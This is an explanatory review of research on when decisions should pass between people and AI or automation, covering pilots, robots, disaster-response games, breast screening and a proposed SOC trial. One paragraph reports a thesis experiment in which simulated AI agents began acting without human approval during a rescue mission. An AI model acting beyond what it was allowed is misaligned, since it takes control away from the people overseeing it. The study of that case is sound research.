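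Even a reliable person will lose track occasionally if control moves often. Suppose the analyst registers each handover correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. Over a shift with 20 handovers, the chance that she misses at least one is

$$1 - 0.98^{20} \approx 33\%$$

With two handovers it is 4%. Halving the number of handovers therefore reduces confusion as well as interruptions, which is another reason to leave a wide gap between the thresholds for switching.

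A permanent display of who holds each decision should help, but only if people look at it and take it in, which many participants in the firefighting experiment apparently didn't. Asking the receiver to accept a decision before it passes to them is safer, because an unanswered request shows that nobody has taken over. Accepting takes a moment of the receiver's attention, and the system needs a plan for requests that stay unanswered.

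### Forced and voluntary handovers among Army aviators

Vogl and colleagues tested how handovers affect trained pilots. Twenty-four US Army aviators, who averaged about 2,590 flight hours, did four tasks at once on a desktop simulator. They pressed buttons when lights came on, changed radio settings when they heard their callsign, used a joystick to keep a drifting circle on a target, and managed fuel levels in two tanks.

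The simulator could automate any of these tasks. It used a model to decide when, because the researchers considered live measurement of pilots' mental states still too unreliable. The model assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of demands. When the score rose above an upper limit, the system chose the task whose automation would reduce the pilot's workload the most. When it fell below a lower limit, the system chose a task to return to the pilot. The automation was designed to achieve a performance score of about 80% on most tasks, so automating everything was not always the best choice.

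Each pilot flew four ten-minute sessions, in varying order. With *voluntary* handovers, a switch changed colour to suggest a handover, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With *forced* handovers, the system made the handover itself and the pilot couldn't reverse it. In two of the sessions, an extra panel showed the estimated workload and the limits, and gave pilots some control over how the system chose.

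Vogl and colleagues gave some scores a minus sign so that higher always meant more workload or more trust. The table converts them back to ordinary values.

| Average | No panel, forced | No panel, voluntary | Panel, forced | Panel, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported workload (0–100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Score on the radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
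| Perception of the current state (0–1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0–1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection of what comes next (0–1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze on the fuel task while automated | 18% | 12% | 33% | 14% |
| Rated trust in the system's performance (1–7) | 3.9 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 |

The clearest result was for comprehension, which averaged 0.84 with voluntary handovers and 0.64 with forced ones. To measure it, the researchers froze the simulation and asked questions such as which tasks had been automated during the last round. Pilots who operate the switches themselves have an advantage on that question. The result is therefore good evidence that voluntary handovers reduce confusion about who is in charge, but weaker evidence that they help pilots understand the rest of the situation. Pilots' perception of the current state, such as which lights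 were on, was slightly worse with voluntary handovers.

Pilots also did much better on the radio task when handovers were voluntary. This may be partly because a forced handover can come halfway through a message. Handover method had no statistically detectable effect on workload overall.

The combined measures of trust favoured voluntary handovers, mainly because pilots spent less time watching tasks they had allowed the system to take. Their ratings of their trust in the system hardly differed. Less watching is an ambiguous sign, since a sensible supervisor would monitor automation that scores only 80%, and pilots who choose what to hand over may choose the task that needs the least watching.

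The published averages don't support Vogl and colleagues' conclusion that the panel increased workload and that pilots should normally fly without it. The panel made a statistically significant difference on only two individual workload measures, multitasking efficiency and the score for watching the lights, and both were better with it. Pilots also predicted upcoming events more accurately with the panel, although their comprehension was lower. Unless the averages have the wrong sign, the study gives a designer little reason to hide how the system makes its choices.

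All four sessions used dynamic allocation, so the study can't show whether the pilots would have done better with a fixed division of the tasks. It also compares only a system that needs the pilot's consent with one the pilot can't overrule. Many real designs fall between these two, with a system that acts first and a person who can reverse the action.

### Who should control the switch?

*Supporting Human-Automation Collaboration Through Dynamic Function Allocation* (Li, Sarter and colleagues, 2013) tested such an intermediate design with people controlling a simulated robotic arm. The system normally chose the level of automation, but operators could override it when they felt the need and had the time. In routine scenarios, this hybrid improved performance and reduced workload. Operators preferred it to a fixed allocation and to a system that switched levels without their input.

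However, Li and colleagues attribute these benefits mainly to excessive use of high levels of automation. If so, a fixed high level might have done about as well in routine work. Heavy use of automation also leaves people less prepared for the cases it can't handle. The override may then be a weak safeguard, because operators mostly use the high levels of automation, where taking over is hardest.

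An experiment on planning gives stronger support for letting a machine divide the work. In Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues (2015), *Decision-making authority, team efficiency and human worker satisfaction in mixed human–robot teams*, 24 people each built Lego kits with a robot and a human assistant. The team had to fetch each kit before assembling it, had only two fetching stations, and had ten minutes to finish each kit after starting it. Depending on the condition, the participant assigned all the tasks, chose only their own, or let the robot assign everything. The robot always decided the order of the tasks.

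| Who divided the work | Time to divide it | Time to build | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 s | 582 s | 897 s |
| Participant chose own tasks, robot the rest | 108 s | 564 s | 672 s |
| Robot | 30 s | 520 s | 550 s |

Participants were most willing to work with the robot again when it divided all the work, although Gombolay and colleagues had expected them to like the middle arrangement best. When people had a say, they gave themselves 11–12% more work than the robot would have given them. But one person disliked losing control, writing that there is "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers."

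The task suited the robot unusually well because it had a clear goal and known times for every job, and the robot had a program built to find good schedules. The participants were dividing the work by hand for the first time. The robot also settled the division before building started, so nobody had to take over a half-finished job. The experiment supports letting a system plan who does what when it can calculate the answer. It doesn't show that a system should take decisions away from people during the work, and forced handovers worked badly with the aviators.

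The two findings are compatible if people object more to being interrupted by a change in the division of work than to having the division planned in advance. A worker who learns the division beforehand can prepare for it, but a pilot cannot prepare when control of the radio settings switches during a message. This explanation remains untested, since the two experiments also used different tasks and participants.

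Giving the human more control after the AI has overstepped may not restore trust either. In *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis (Kroon, 2025), 30 people each led a simulated search and rescue mission with two artificial agents. About a third of the way through, the agents began acting without approval. An agent then promised to do better, and in one of the two groups it also lowered its own autonomy and offered to let the person restrict its cooperation with the other agent. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups, though with so few people the study could have missed a moderate effect.

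A pilot who has lost consciousness can't consent to a change in allocation, and someone who is badly overloaded may not see the request. Vogl and colleagues therefore reserve forced takeovers for emergencies such as an imminent collision, and want the system to explain them and let the pilot regain control quickly. A middle option is for the system to announce a change and make it unless the person refuses within a few seconds. Silence then counts as agreement, which helps if the person is overloaded but is risky if they missed the message.

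### The case for fixing roles in advance

People who do dangerous work often want a machine to behave predictably. Gombolay and colleagues cite research in which members of police tactical teams were reluctant to use a robot because it would add uncertainty to an operation. If the robot always opens doors and an officer always decides whether to enter, each can act without first checking what the other is doing. Gonzalez and colleagues found that defined responsibilities help teams, which also suggests a benefit from fixed allocation.

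A dynamic allocation can also be predictable if its rule is simple. "The robot keeps searching until it finds a victim, then asks" is easy to learn, even though it changes who decides. A rule based on a hidden estimate of someone's mental workload is much harder to anticipate. A fixed allocation can become unpredictable if the officer who makes every decision is busy, because nobody knows when the next decision will come.

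In the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a contest run by the US military's research agency, robots had to carry out tasks in a mock disaster. According to an account that Gombolay and colleagues summarise, the most common strategy was for a supervisor to approve a small set of actions at each step. Teams used more autonomy where they could and returned to manual control when it failed. This simple arrangement of one main way of working and a fallback is a mild form of dynamic allocation.

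Fixed roles are also easier to train and test, because the team has to practise only one allocation and no handovers. The aviators' simulator has four tasks, each of which can be assigned to the pilot or the automation, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible allocations. Any of the four tasks can be handed over from each allocation, which gives 64 different handovers. With ten tasks there would be 1,024 allocations and 10,240 handovers.

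Designers can avoid most of this growth by permitting only a few combinations. A SOC with three modes, such as normal, busy and under attack, has six possible changes between modes, so a team could rehearse them all. This sacrifices some flexibility, because a mode that suits most decisions will suit a few badly. A fixed allocation should be tested under heavy workloads too, because people will eventually have to use it when they are overloaded.

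Accountability is a harder problem for dynamic allocation. In the example of the analyst and the file server, customers' medical records might leave the company at 14:13. If authority passes to the analyst when the AI sends its message, she is responsible at 14:13 for a decision she has known about for two minutes and doesn't yet understand. If authority passes only when she accepts the case, no analyst has authority over the decision at 14:13, and the people who designed and approved the handover are responsible. The second rule is fairer, and it also gives the organisation a reason to make handovers quicker.

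To apply it, investigators need a log of when the AI sent the request, when the analyst opened and accepted it, what caused the handover, and what information she received. From this log they can tell who had authority, but not whether four minutes of reading was enough.

People may feel responsible before they can do anything useful. In Andersson and Othman's experiment, participants felt more responsible when the vehicle could ask them to take over than when it needed no input, without a corresponding increase in mental workload. Feeling responsible is welcome if it makes people attentive, but it would be unfair to treat it as proof that they had control, particularly as the participants were watching videos and had little else to do.

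A fixed rule doesn't guarantee clear accountability either. An organisation can declare analysts responsible for every alert but give them time to open only a third. If an alert were missed, investigators would quickly find the responsible person, but this would be of little use because that person may not have had time to open the alert.

### When an opponent can pull the trigger

In most of the experiments, nobody was trying to make the system switch at the wrong time, but a SOC's attackers have reason to try. If a long queue causes decisions to pass to the AI, an attacker can set off thousands of harmless alerts and then carry out the real attack while the AI is in charge. If the system hands unfamiliar cases to people, an attacker can keep the analysts occupied with strange but harmless traffic. This is an argument for fixed allocation, which has no switching trigger for an attacker to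 manipulate.

Suppose a security operations centre (SOC) receives 500 alerts a day and its analysts can review all of them. The analysts recognise 90% of attacks of a certain kind, and the AI recognises 60%. An attacker then adds 2,000 false alerts, so the analysts can review only one alert in five, chosen at random.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught normally | Caught during the flood |
|---|---|---|
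| Analysts always decide | 90% | 18% |
| AI always decides | 60% | 60% |
| All alerts pass to the AI when the queue is too long | 90% | 60% |
| Analysts review what they can and the AI takes the rest | 90% | 66% |

The first row assumes that alerts nobody opens lead to no action, so the analysts catch $0.2 \times 90\% = 18\%$. In the last row, the AI adds $0.8 \times 60\% = 48\%$. Flooding harms the two dynamic arrangements, but less than it harms analysts who must decide everything. Only the AI that always decides is unaffected, and it is never better than the arrangement in the last row.

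Suppose instead that the attacker has found a method that the AI catches only 5% of the time. Passing everything to the AI then reduces detection during the flood to 5%, compared with 18% for analysts working alone and 22% when the alerts are shared. A design that moves every decision at once is therefore dangerous, because the attacker knows exactly who will be deciding. These figures cover only missed attacks. An AI that wrongly blocks many harmless users during the flood would do additional damage, which might be what the attacker wants.

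Designers can make the trigger harder to manipulate. If the system groups identical alerts before measuring the queue, 2,000 copies of one false alert count as a single item, and the attacker has to invent different ones. The system can also require more than one kind of evidence before switching. *Implementing Adaptive Function Allocation*, a study of people doing several tasks in an aviation simulation, supports basing changes on a combination of the operator's performance and the state of the mission. The study aimed to help pilots, but the same approach would require an attacker to influence both signals to force a change. However, a genuine overload may also fail to meet both conditions in time.

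### Fixed limits with dynamic allocation inside them

An organisation can fix the allocation of decisions where a wrong allocation would be worst and allocate the rest dynamically. In a SOC, the AI might always block addresses already known to be malicious, and only a person might shut down a hospital's servers. Alerts between these extremes could go to either the AI or a person, depending on the queue. The governance rules in the HAAS simulation worked similarly.

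Limiting which decisions can switch between people and AI addresses much of the case for fixed roles and keeps some of the benefits of switching. If a tenth of the decisions are reserved for people, the organisation loses only the benefits of switching on that tenth. Testers can concentrate on the handovers the limits allow. An attacker who floods the queue can still change who judges a suspicious login, but can't change who may disconnect the hospital.

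Limits can also cover when and how often decisions are reassigned. A rule could bar the system from moving a decision that somebody is already working on, or from making more than a set number of changes in an hour. For the analyst who notices 98% of handovers, a limit of five per shift would keep the chance of missing any below 10%.

A fixed limit gives protection only if the person it names is available. Suppose only the head of security may disconnect the servers, and an attack begins at three in the morning while she is asleep. The AI then has to wait, and the attack may do more damage in the meantime. The organisation needs a deputy and a holding action that limits the damage without shutting everything down. Under the account in the military paper on meaningful human control, a person might also decide in advance that the AI may disconnect a particular server if it detects a particular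 kind of attack.

Supervisors will sometimes want to lift a limit during a crisis. If they can do so easily, an attacker has a reason to create a crisis to get the limit lifted. If they can't do so at all, a rule written for ordinary circumstances may cause a disaster in a crisis. Requiring two people to agree is a reasonable compromise when there are a few minutes to decide. When there are only seconds, the organisation has to decide beforehand whether the limit can be lifted.

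### Choosing an arrangement

A fixed allocation is better when the same party decides better in nearly all conditions, or when the better party changes so regularly that handovers can be scheduled in advance. It is also better when whoever takes over wouldn't have time to understand the situation before the decision is due. An engineer who needs six minutes to catch up can't help with a decision due in one, however good her judgement. She should either be responsible for the decision from the start and follow events throughout, or leave it to the AI.

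Dynamic allocation becomes more attractive when conditions change for longer than a handover takes, and when one party is then clearly better. Who should start the change depends on the time available and on who can detect the need:

| Who controls the switch | Suitable conditions |
|---|---|
| Human | The person has attention to spare and knows things that the sensors don't pick up |
| System proposes, human agrees | There is time to answer, and an unanswered proposal does little harm |
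| System switches, human can reverse it | The person may be too busy to answer, and either party can easily undo the change |
| System switches without appeal | The person may be unable to act, and even a short delay could be disastrous |

One job may need several of these rules. An aircraft's automation might take over without asking when the plane is about to hit the ground, offer to handle the radio during a busy approach, and let the pilot decide when to use the autopilot on a quiet stretch. The crew could always be the ones to decide whether to continue a dangerous mission. Pilots would have to learn four rules instead of one, so the designer should have evidence that each additional rule prevents more errors than it causes.

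## Do the results hold outside simplified virtual environments?

Most of the evidence on sharing decisions with AI comes from simulators and games. *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (Hughes and Habli, 2026) reviewed 54 experiments on human-AI teams. Twenty-nine used experimental or simulated set-ups, 17 used commercial games such as *Overcooked* and *Rocket League*, six used games built for research, and two took place in coursework. The most common team was one person and one AI. Many of these experiments did not study dynamic allocation, but those that did mostly used similar settings.

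### What the virtual studies leave out

Perfect information makes dynamic allocation look better than it would in the real world. In the firefighting game, the robot received the exact temperature and the exact number of minutes before the building would collapse. At a real fire, nobody knows when the building will collapse, and a robot has to measure the temperature through smoke. Bad estimates make dynamic allocation worse but don't affect fixed allocation, which doesn't use them.

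Having few types of decision could favor either dynamic or fixed allocation. The firefighting game had four, so people could learn when the robot would hand a decision over, which would be much harder with forty. But a good allocation of four types is also easy to choose in advance, so fixed allocation may look better in the game than it would in more varied work.

Fatigue is one of the main reasons for moving decisions away from people, but sessions of eight or fifteen minutes are too short for people to tire, so the results understate the benefit of dynamic allocation. The sessions are also too short for people to grow complacent or lose skill at tasks the AI now does for them, which makes dynamic allocation look better than it would over longer use.

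Many participants are students or other volunteers. Professionals probably cope better with pressure, so switching would reduce their errors less. In the earlier example, the person errs on 25% of decisions when overloaded, and ideal switching lowers the overall error rate by 4.2 percentage points compared with the best fixed allocation. If an experienced person erred on only 13% when overloaded, leaving every decision to that person would give an overall error rate of 8.2%, and ideal switching would lower it by just 0.4 points. But professionals may also be better at noticing when to take a decision back from the AI, which would make dynamic allocation safer.

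Testing one person with one AI probably makes dynamic allocation look better than it would in a larger team. There, someone has to work out which colleague should receive a decision, and the others may need to know that it has been reassigned. The team can also pass work from an overloaded person to a rested one, so the AI is no longer the only alternative.

The absence of real harm could bias the results for or against dynamic allocation. A slow handover in a game only lowers the score, which makes dynamic allocation look better than it would where delays cause harm. But when mistakes do little damage, there is also little benefit in giving a difficult decision to the better party, as in the shared-office experiment.

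Finally, many of the AI partners followed simple rules, while the AI systems of 2026 are far more capable. As in the earlier calculation, a more accurate AI can raise or lower the benefit of switching, depending on how good the person is at the job. Better summaries from the AI might also shorten handovers.

### Why researchers still need simulations

Simulations let researchers study who should make rescue decisions in a fire without endangering anyone. Researchers can also give every participant the same emergency at the same point, then repeat it with one change. Physical trials are harder to control and take more people to run, because someone has to be ready to stop a robot before it falls or hits a person.

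Some researchers claim that results from simulated tasks correlate strongly with real operations, but this may not be true of every result. For example, a simulator may reproduce how long people take to read a message, but not how carefully they check an AI's work when lives depend on it. The most direct way to find out is to test the same system in both settings.

### The same switching system in a simulator and a building

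Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, studied a system for steering a search robot. The operator could drive by remote control or let the robot find its own way to a chosen point. In the mixed-initiative version, either the operator or the system could switch between the two modes at any time.

The system compares the robot's speed with the speed recommended by a planner that has an idealised map without obstacles. It smooths the shortfall, $e_t$, so that a brief stop doesn't cause a switch:

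$$E_t = 0.06\,e_t + 0.94\,E_{t-1}$$

A smoothed shortfall, $E_t$, of about 0.07 metres per second is enough to trigger a switch. The largest possible shortfall is 0.1, so if a robot that was on schedule stops completely, $E_t$ passes 0.07 after 20 readings. Chiou and colleagues chose these values to match when people in an earlier experiment decided to switch. Another rule prevents a switch while the robot is reversing, because the driver may be freeing it from a corner.

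In the simulated test, 16 people drove a robot through a maze and back. Artificial sensor noise disrupted the robot's navigation in one area, and operators had to compare pictures of rotated objects in another. In the physical test, 12 people searched part of a university building for stuffed animals that represented victims, and marked their findings on a floor plan. An unmapped box narrowed a doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with the robot's laser, and one office had weak Wi-Fi.

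| Who could switch modes | Average time, simulated robot | Average time, physical robot |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (remote control only) | Not tested | 366.3 s |
| Operator | 418.5 s | 327.9 s |
| System | 392.3 s | Not tested |
| Either | 374.2 s | 349.5 s |

In the maze, people finished 44 seconds sooner when either side could switch than when only the operator could. In the building, they took about 22 seconds longer when either side could switch, but this difference was not statistically significant.

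Practice may explain much of the gain in the maze, because the same people had done the operator-only version seven months earlier. The system also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches in an average mixed-initiative run there. In the building, each person tried all the versions and the order varied, so the physical test may have given a less favourable result partly because it was a fairer comparison.

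But a fault also appeared in the building that had not been apparent in the maze. When some operators drove the robot up to a hazard sign to read it, the system detected that the robot was no longer making progress and switched to autonomous navigation, so the operators switched back. Operators and the system together made 15.1 switches per run, compared with 9.1 when only the operator could switch. Runs in which the system switched more often took longer, though this may be partly because it switched more often for people who were already struggling.

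The trigger worked in the maze because following the route was nearly the whole task. In the building, people had good reasons to leave the route, and the system couldn't distinguish this from neglect. Other triggers could fail in the same way. For example, an analyst who spends twenty minutes on one alert may be overloaded or may have found something important.

The building test supports letting the operator switch between remote control and autonomous navigation. When people could switch, they finished 38 seconds sooner than when they had only remote control, and they reported less workload. However, the researchers didn't test a robot that always navigated by itself in the building, so the result doesn't show whether switching is better than full-time autonomy.

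An organisation may also refuse to use autonomy it already has. Chiou and colleagues note that after the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, a lack of trust in autonomous systems led operators to drive robots entirely by remote control, even though the robots had autonomous functions.

### Disaster response on foot

Ramchurn, Wu and colleagues tested a planning agent in AtomicOrchid, a game that people play outdoors with a simulated danger (*Human–agent collaboration for disaster response*, 2016). They point out that purely computational simulations tend to assume responders understand and obey every instruction.

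Eight players with smartphones had 30 minutes to carry 16 targets to safety before a virtual radioactive cloud reached them. Each target needed two players with particular roles. An injured person, for example, needed a medic and a firefighter. A member of the research team acted as commander and could see the whole cloud, while players saw only the radiation reading at their own location.

In one session, the commander and players planned the rescues themselves. In two other sessions, an AI agent sent players their tasks and partners. If a player rejected a task, the agent calculated a new plan. The commander could also intervene.

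| Result | No planning agent | Agent, first session | Agent, second session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets rescued | 8 | 12 | 11 |
| Average health at the end (out of 100) | 40 | 91 | 72 |

Without the agent, the commander sent 43 task instructions, but only two led to a rescue. The players arranged the other six rescues themselves. When the agent assigned the tasks, players accepted 24 of 52 assignments and completed 15 of those. They rejected 11, all of which would have split up an existing pair or sent someone to a more distant partner. Proposed partners were on average 86 metres apart in rejected assignments and 12 metres apart in accepted ones.

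Once the agent was assigning tasks, most of the commander's messages warned players about radiation or directed them around it. The commander also corrected some of the agent's plans. In one case, the agent calculated that the cloud would reach a target before the players could, but it had underestimated how fast they could run. The commander sent them anyway, and they saved the target.

This is useful evidence that people can work with an AI planner while running around outdoors, and that they need a quick way to refuse its plans. But it's weak evidence about the size of the benefit, because the study had only three sessions, each with different players and a different commander, and the 24 players were mostly students. Ramchurn and colleagues wanted to learn how people used the agent and did not try to obtain statistically significant results.

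The trials also don't compare dynamic with fixed allocation. The agent proposed tasks throughout two sessions, and people planned throughout the third. Players and commanders could overrule individual proposals, but planning didn't switch between people and the agent as the pressure rose and fell.

Fischer, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2017) used the same game in *In-the-loop or on-the-loop?* to study where a human check should go. In one version, the agent sent tasks straight to the players and headquarters could intervene. In the other, headquarters had to approve or edit each plan first. They suggest that approval beforehand may be preferable when unforeseen problems arise. But requiring approval would make every team wait whenever headquarters was overloaded. A designer might therefore require it only while headquarters had time to give it, though neither version tested this.

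### Robots on a physical search course

In the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, competing teams used robots to search tunnels, underground urban spaces and caves for objects such as backpacks and mannequins representing survivors. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, used the robots of a team that had tied for the top score in the final. They ran twelve 30-minute searches, each with three or four robots and 16 hidden objects, on courses at a test site in Brisbane.

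In six searches, an operator could redirect the robots or drive them by remote control. In the other six, the robots chose where to explore, and staff could stop them only to prevent damage or injury. In both conditions, an operator checked the robots' reports of objects.

| Result | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects found, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
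| Safety-related events | 2 | 3 |
| Average time from detection to operator's review | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to scored report | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |

Operators helped most when robots reached obstacles they couldn't pass on their own. In one pair of searches, a narrow gap kept the autonomous robots out of part of the course, but an operator got the robots through in the other search. The benefit could disappear on easier ground. In the last pair of searches, the autonomous robots found all 16 objects four minutes sooner than the robots with an operator.

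Intervening also seems to have slowed operators in reporting detected objects, the one job they had in both searches. A detected object took about 3 minutes 24 seconds to become a scored report when operators could direct the robots, and about 1 minute 39 seconds when they couldn't. The order of the searches may explain part of this difference, because operators always did the autonomous search second, after seeing a search of the same course.

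The rules for reporting objects also differed. Operators could correct a robot's mistake about what or where an object was only in the searches where they could intervene. One operator said he scored a point by working out an object's position from the map. Some of the nine additional objects may therefore have come from better reports rather than from better allocation of decisions about where to search.

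The study compared an adaptable allocation, in which operators could intervene whenever they chose, with one fixed allocation. It had no condition in which a person always directed the search. The robots worked under an operator's general direction for 70% of the time and without any direction for only 12%, so the study mainly compared human guidance with none. It provides little evidence about whether control changed at the right moments.

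The interviews suggest that operators sometimes misjudged when to take over. One operator said he had wanted to intervene more often partly because he was in a worse mood than the day before. Another recalled an earlier cave search in which operators distrusted the robots, took control and rolled them over. After watching the robots search autonomously, both operators trusted them more and spoke of leaving them alone more in future. Both had done about 100 previous runs, so even experts can make this mistake if they rarely see what the AI does without them.

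### A more demanding flight simulator

Paul and colleagues use a fighter simulator, STAR-SKY, to study how pilots and AI should share control. It includes some of the complications that simpler games omit. Participants receive a written mission order and must respect no-fly zones, stay out of a neutral country's airspace, handle radio messages and annotate a map using information from a drone.

In the pilot data, missions averaged 9.25 minutes when the AI recommended takeovers and 10.44 minutes without assistance. Reported alertness was 4.37 out of five with the recommendations and 2.75 without them. This is encouraging because help from an AI could make people less alert. But the flights took place in a fixed order, so these figures are as hard to interpret as the performance gains.

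Participants also wore sensors that recorded their heart rate, breathing and blood oxygen in the front of the brain. The paper doesn't report the sensor results, so we can't yet tell whether the sensors detect overload reliably enough to trigger a change. Paul and colleagues envisage a system that can take control without waiting for the pilot when time is short, but the data cover only recommendations that the pilot could refuse. So far, STAR-SKY is mainly useful as a setting for a larger experiment.

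### Two narrower forms of allocation in practice

Some fighter aircraft, including the F-16, have automatic ground-collision avoidance. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot hasn't reacted, it rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and then returns control. The system therefore allocates control dynamically in real flights.

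However, the system has an unusually narrow trigger. It responds to one emergency, which it can predict from the aircraft's position and motion, and almost any pilot would want the same response. It doesn't have to estimate how tired the pilot is or weigh one aim of the mission against another. Its success therefore supports automatic takeover in similar emergencies, but gives little reason to expect that a system could safely assign radio duties based on a workload estimate.

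In the Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening, an AI gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. Mammograms in the comparison group had the standard two readings. Radiologists in the AI group did far fewer readings and found no fewer cancers.

MASAI tested its allocation on real patients, as few of the other studies did. But the allocation depended on the case and not on changing workload, so a mammogram would get the same number of readers however busy or tired the radiologists were. A radiologist read every examination, so the trial didn't test giving the AI sole authority over any of them.

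### A field study that would settle the question

A security operations center (SOC) would be a good place for a decisive study because it handles many decisions, its workload varies, and its software already records who did what. Fires are too rare and too different from one another for a first trial.

The trial should compare a dynamic allocation with the best fixed one that the organisation can design from several months of its own records. The fixed allocation should assign each kind of alert to people or AI, and could follow a timetable if busy periods are predictable. It should also include a rule for alerts that nobody has time to open. In the dynamic allocation, the AI would take more routine alerts as the queue grew and gradually return them to people as it shrank. Both allocations should use the same AI, the same staffing and the same absolute limits, such as requiring a person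 to approve shutting down a critical server.

Changing the arrangement every shift would confuse analysts about who was in charge, so each centre should use one arrangement for four weeks at a time, in random order. The researchers should exclude the first week of each period from the main analysis.

The main measure should be the share of attacks that the team stops before a set deadline, so that a correct decision made too late counts as a failure. Real attacks are too rare, and too often go undiscovered, to be enough for measuring this share, so security testers would need to plant harmless imitation attacks among the ordinary alerts without telling the analysts which they were.

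Suppose the fixed allocation stops 80% of planted attacks during busy shifts and the dynamic one stops 85%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of planted attacks needed under each arrangement is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(0.80 \times 0.20 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 900$$

Attacks in the same shift share the same analysts, so their results will be correlated. With five planted attacks per shift and a correlation of 0.05 between them, the number of attacks needed rises by a fifth, to about 1,080 per arrangement, or 217 busy shifts. If one shift in ten is busy, each arrangement needs 2,170 shifts in total.

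Six centres working three shifts a day would provide nine shifts a day for each arrangement. They would need about 241 days of usable data, which would take about 321 days to collect if the first week of each four-week period is left out. A year is therefore a reasonable minimum, and the trial would need more centres if results also varied widely between centres or periods.

The researchers should also record how many harmless users the SOC blocks, how long decisions take, how often analysts miss a handover, and how demanding they find the work. Every few months, analysts should judge a set of test alerts without the AI to check whether they are losing skill. Because everyone would work under both arrangements, these tests couldn't show which one caused any loss. That would require many more centres, each assigned to a single arrangement for the year.

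The AI will probably improve during such a long trial. The centres should install any new version under both arrangements at once, and the researchers should analyse the results for each version separately. They should also check whether the fixed allocation is still the best fixed option, since the dynamic system could otherwise perform better only because the fixed allocation was out of date.

Some tests should stay in the simulator. To test whether the timing of switches matters, researchers would have to deliberately make some switches at bad moments, which would be irresponsible in a centre defending a hospital. Testers who know the switching rule should also try to exploit it in a separate exercise before the field trial begins.

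A SOC would have good reason to adopt the dynamic arrangement if it stopped clearly more attacks in busy shifts and at least as many in quiet ones, without blocking many more harmless users. If both did equally well, the fixed arrangement would be better because it is easier to teach and test. A fire service would still need its own trial, because its robots have to sense conditions inside a burning building and its commanders can't undo a decision to send someone in.
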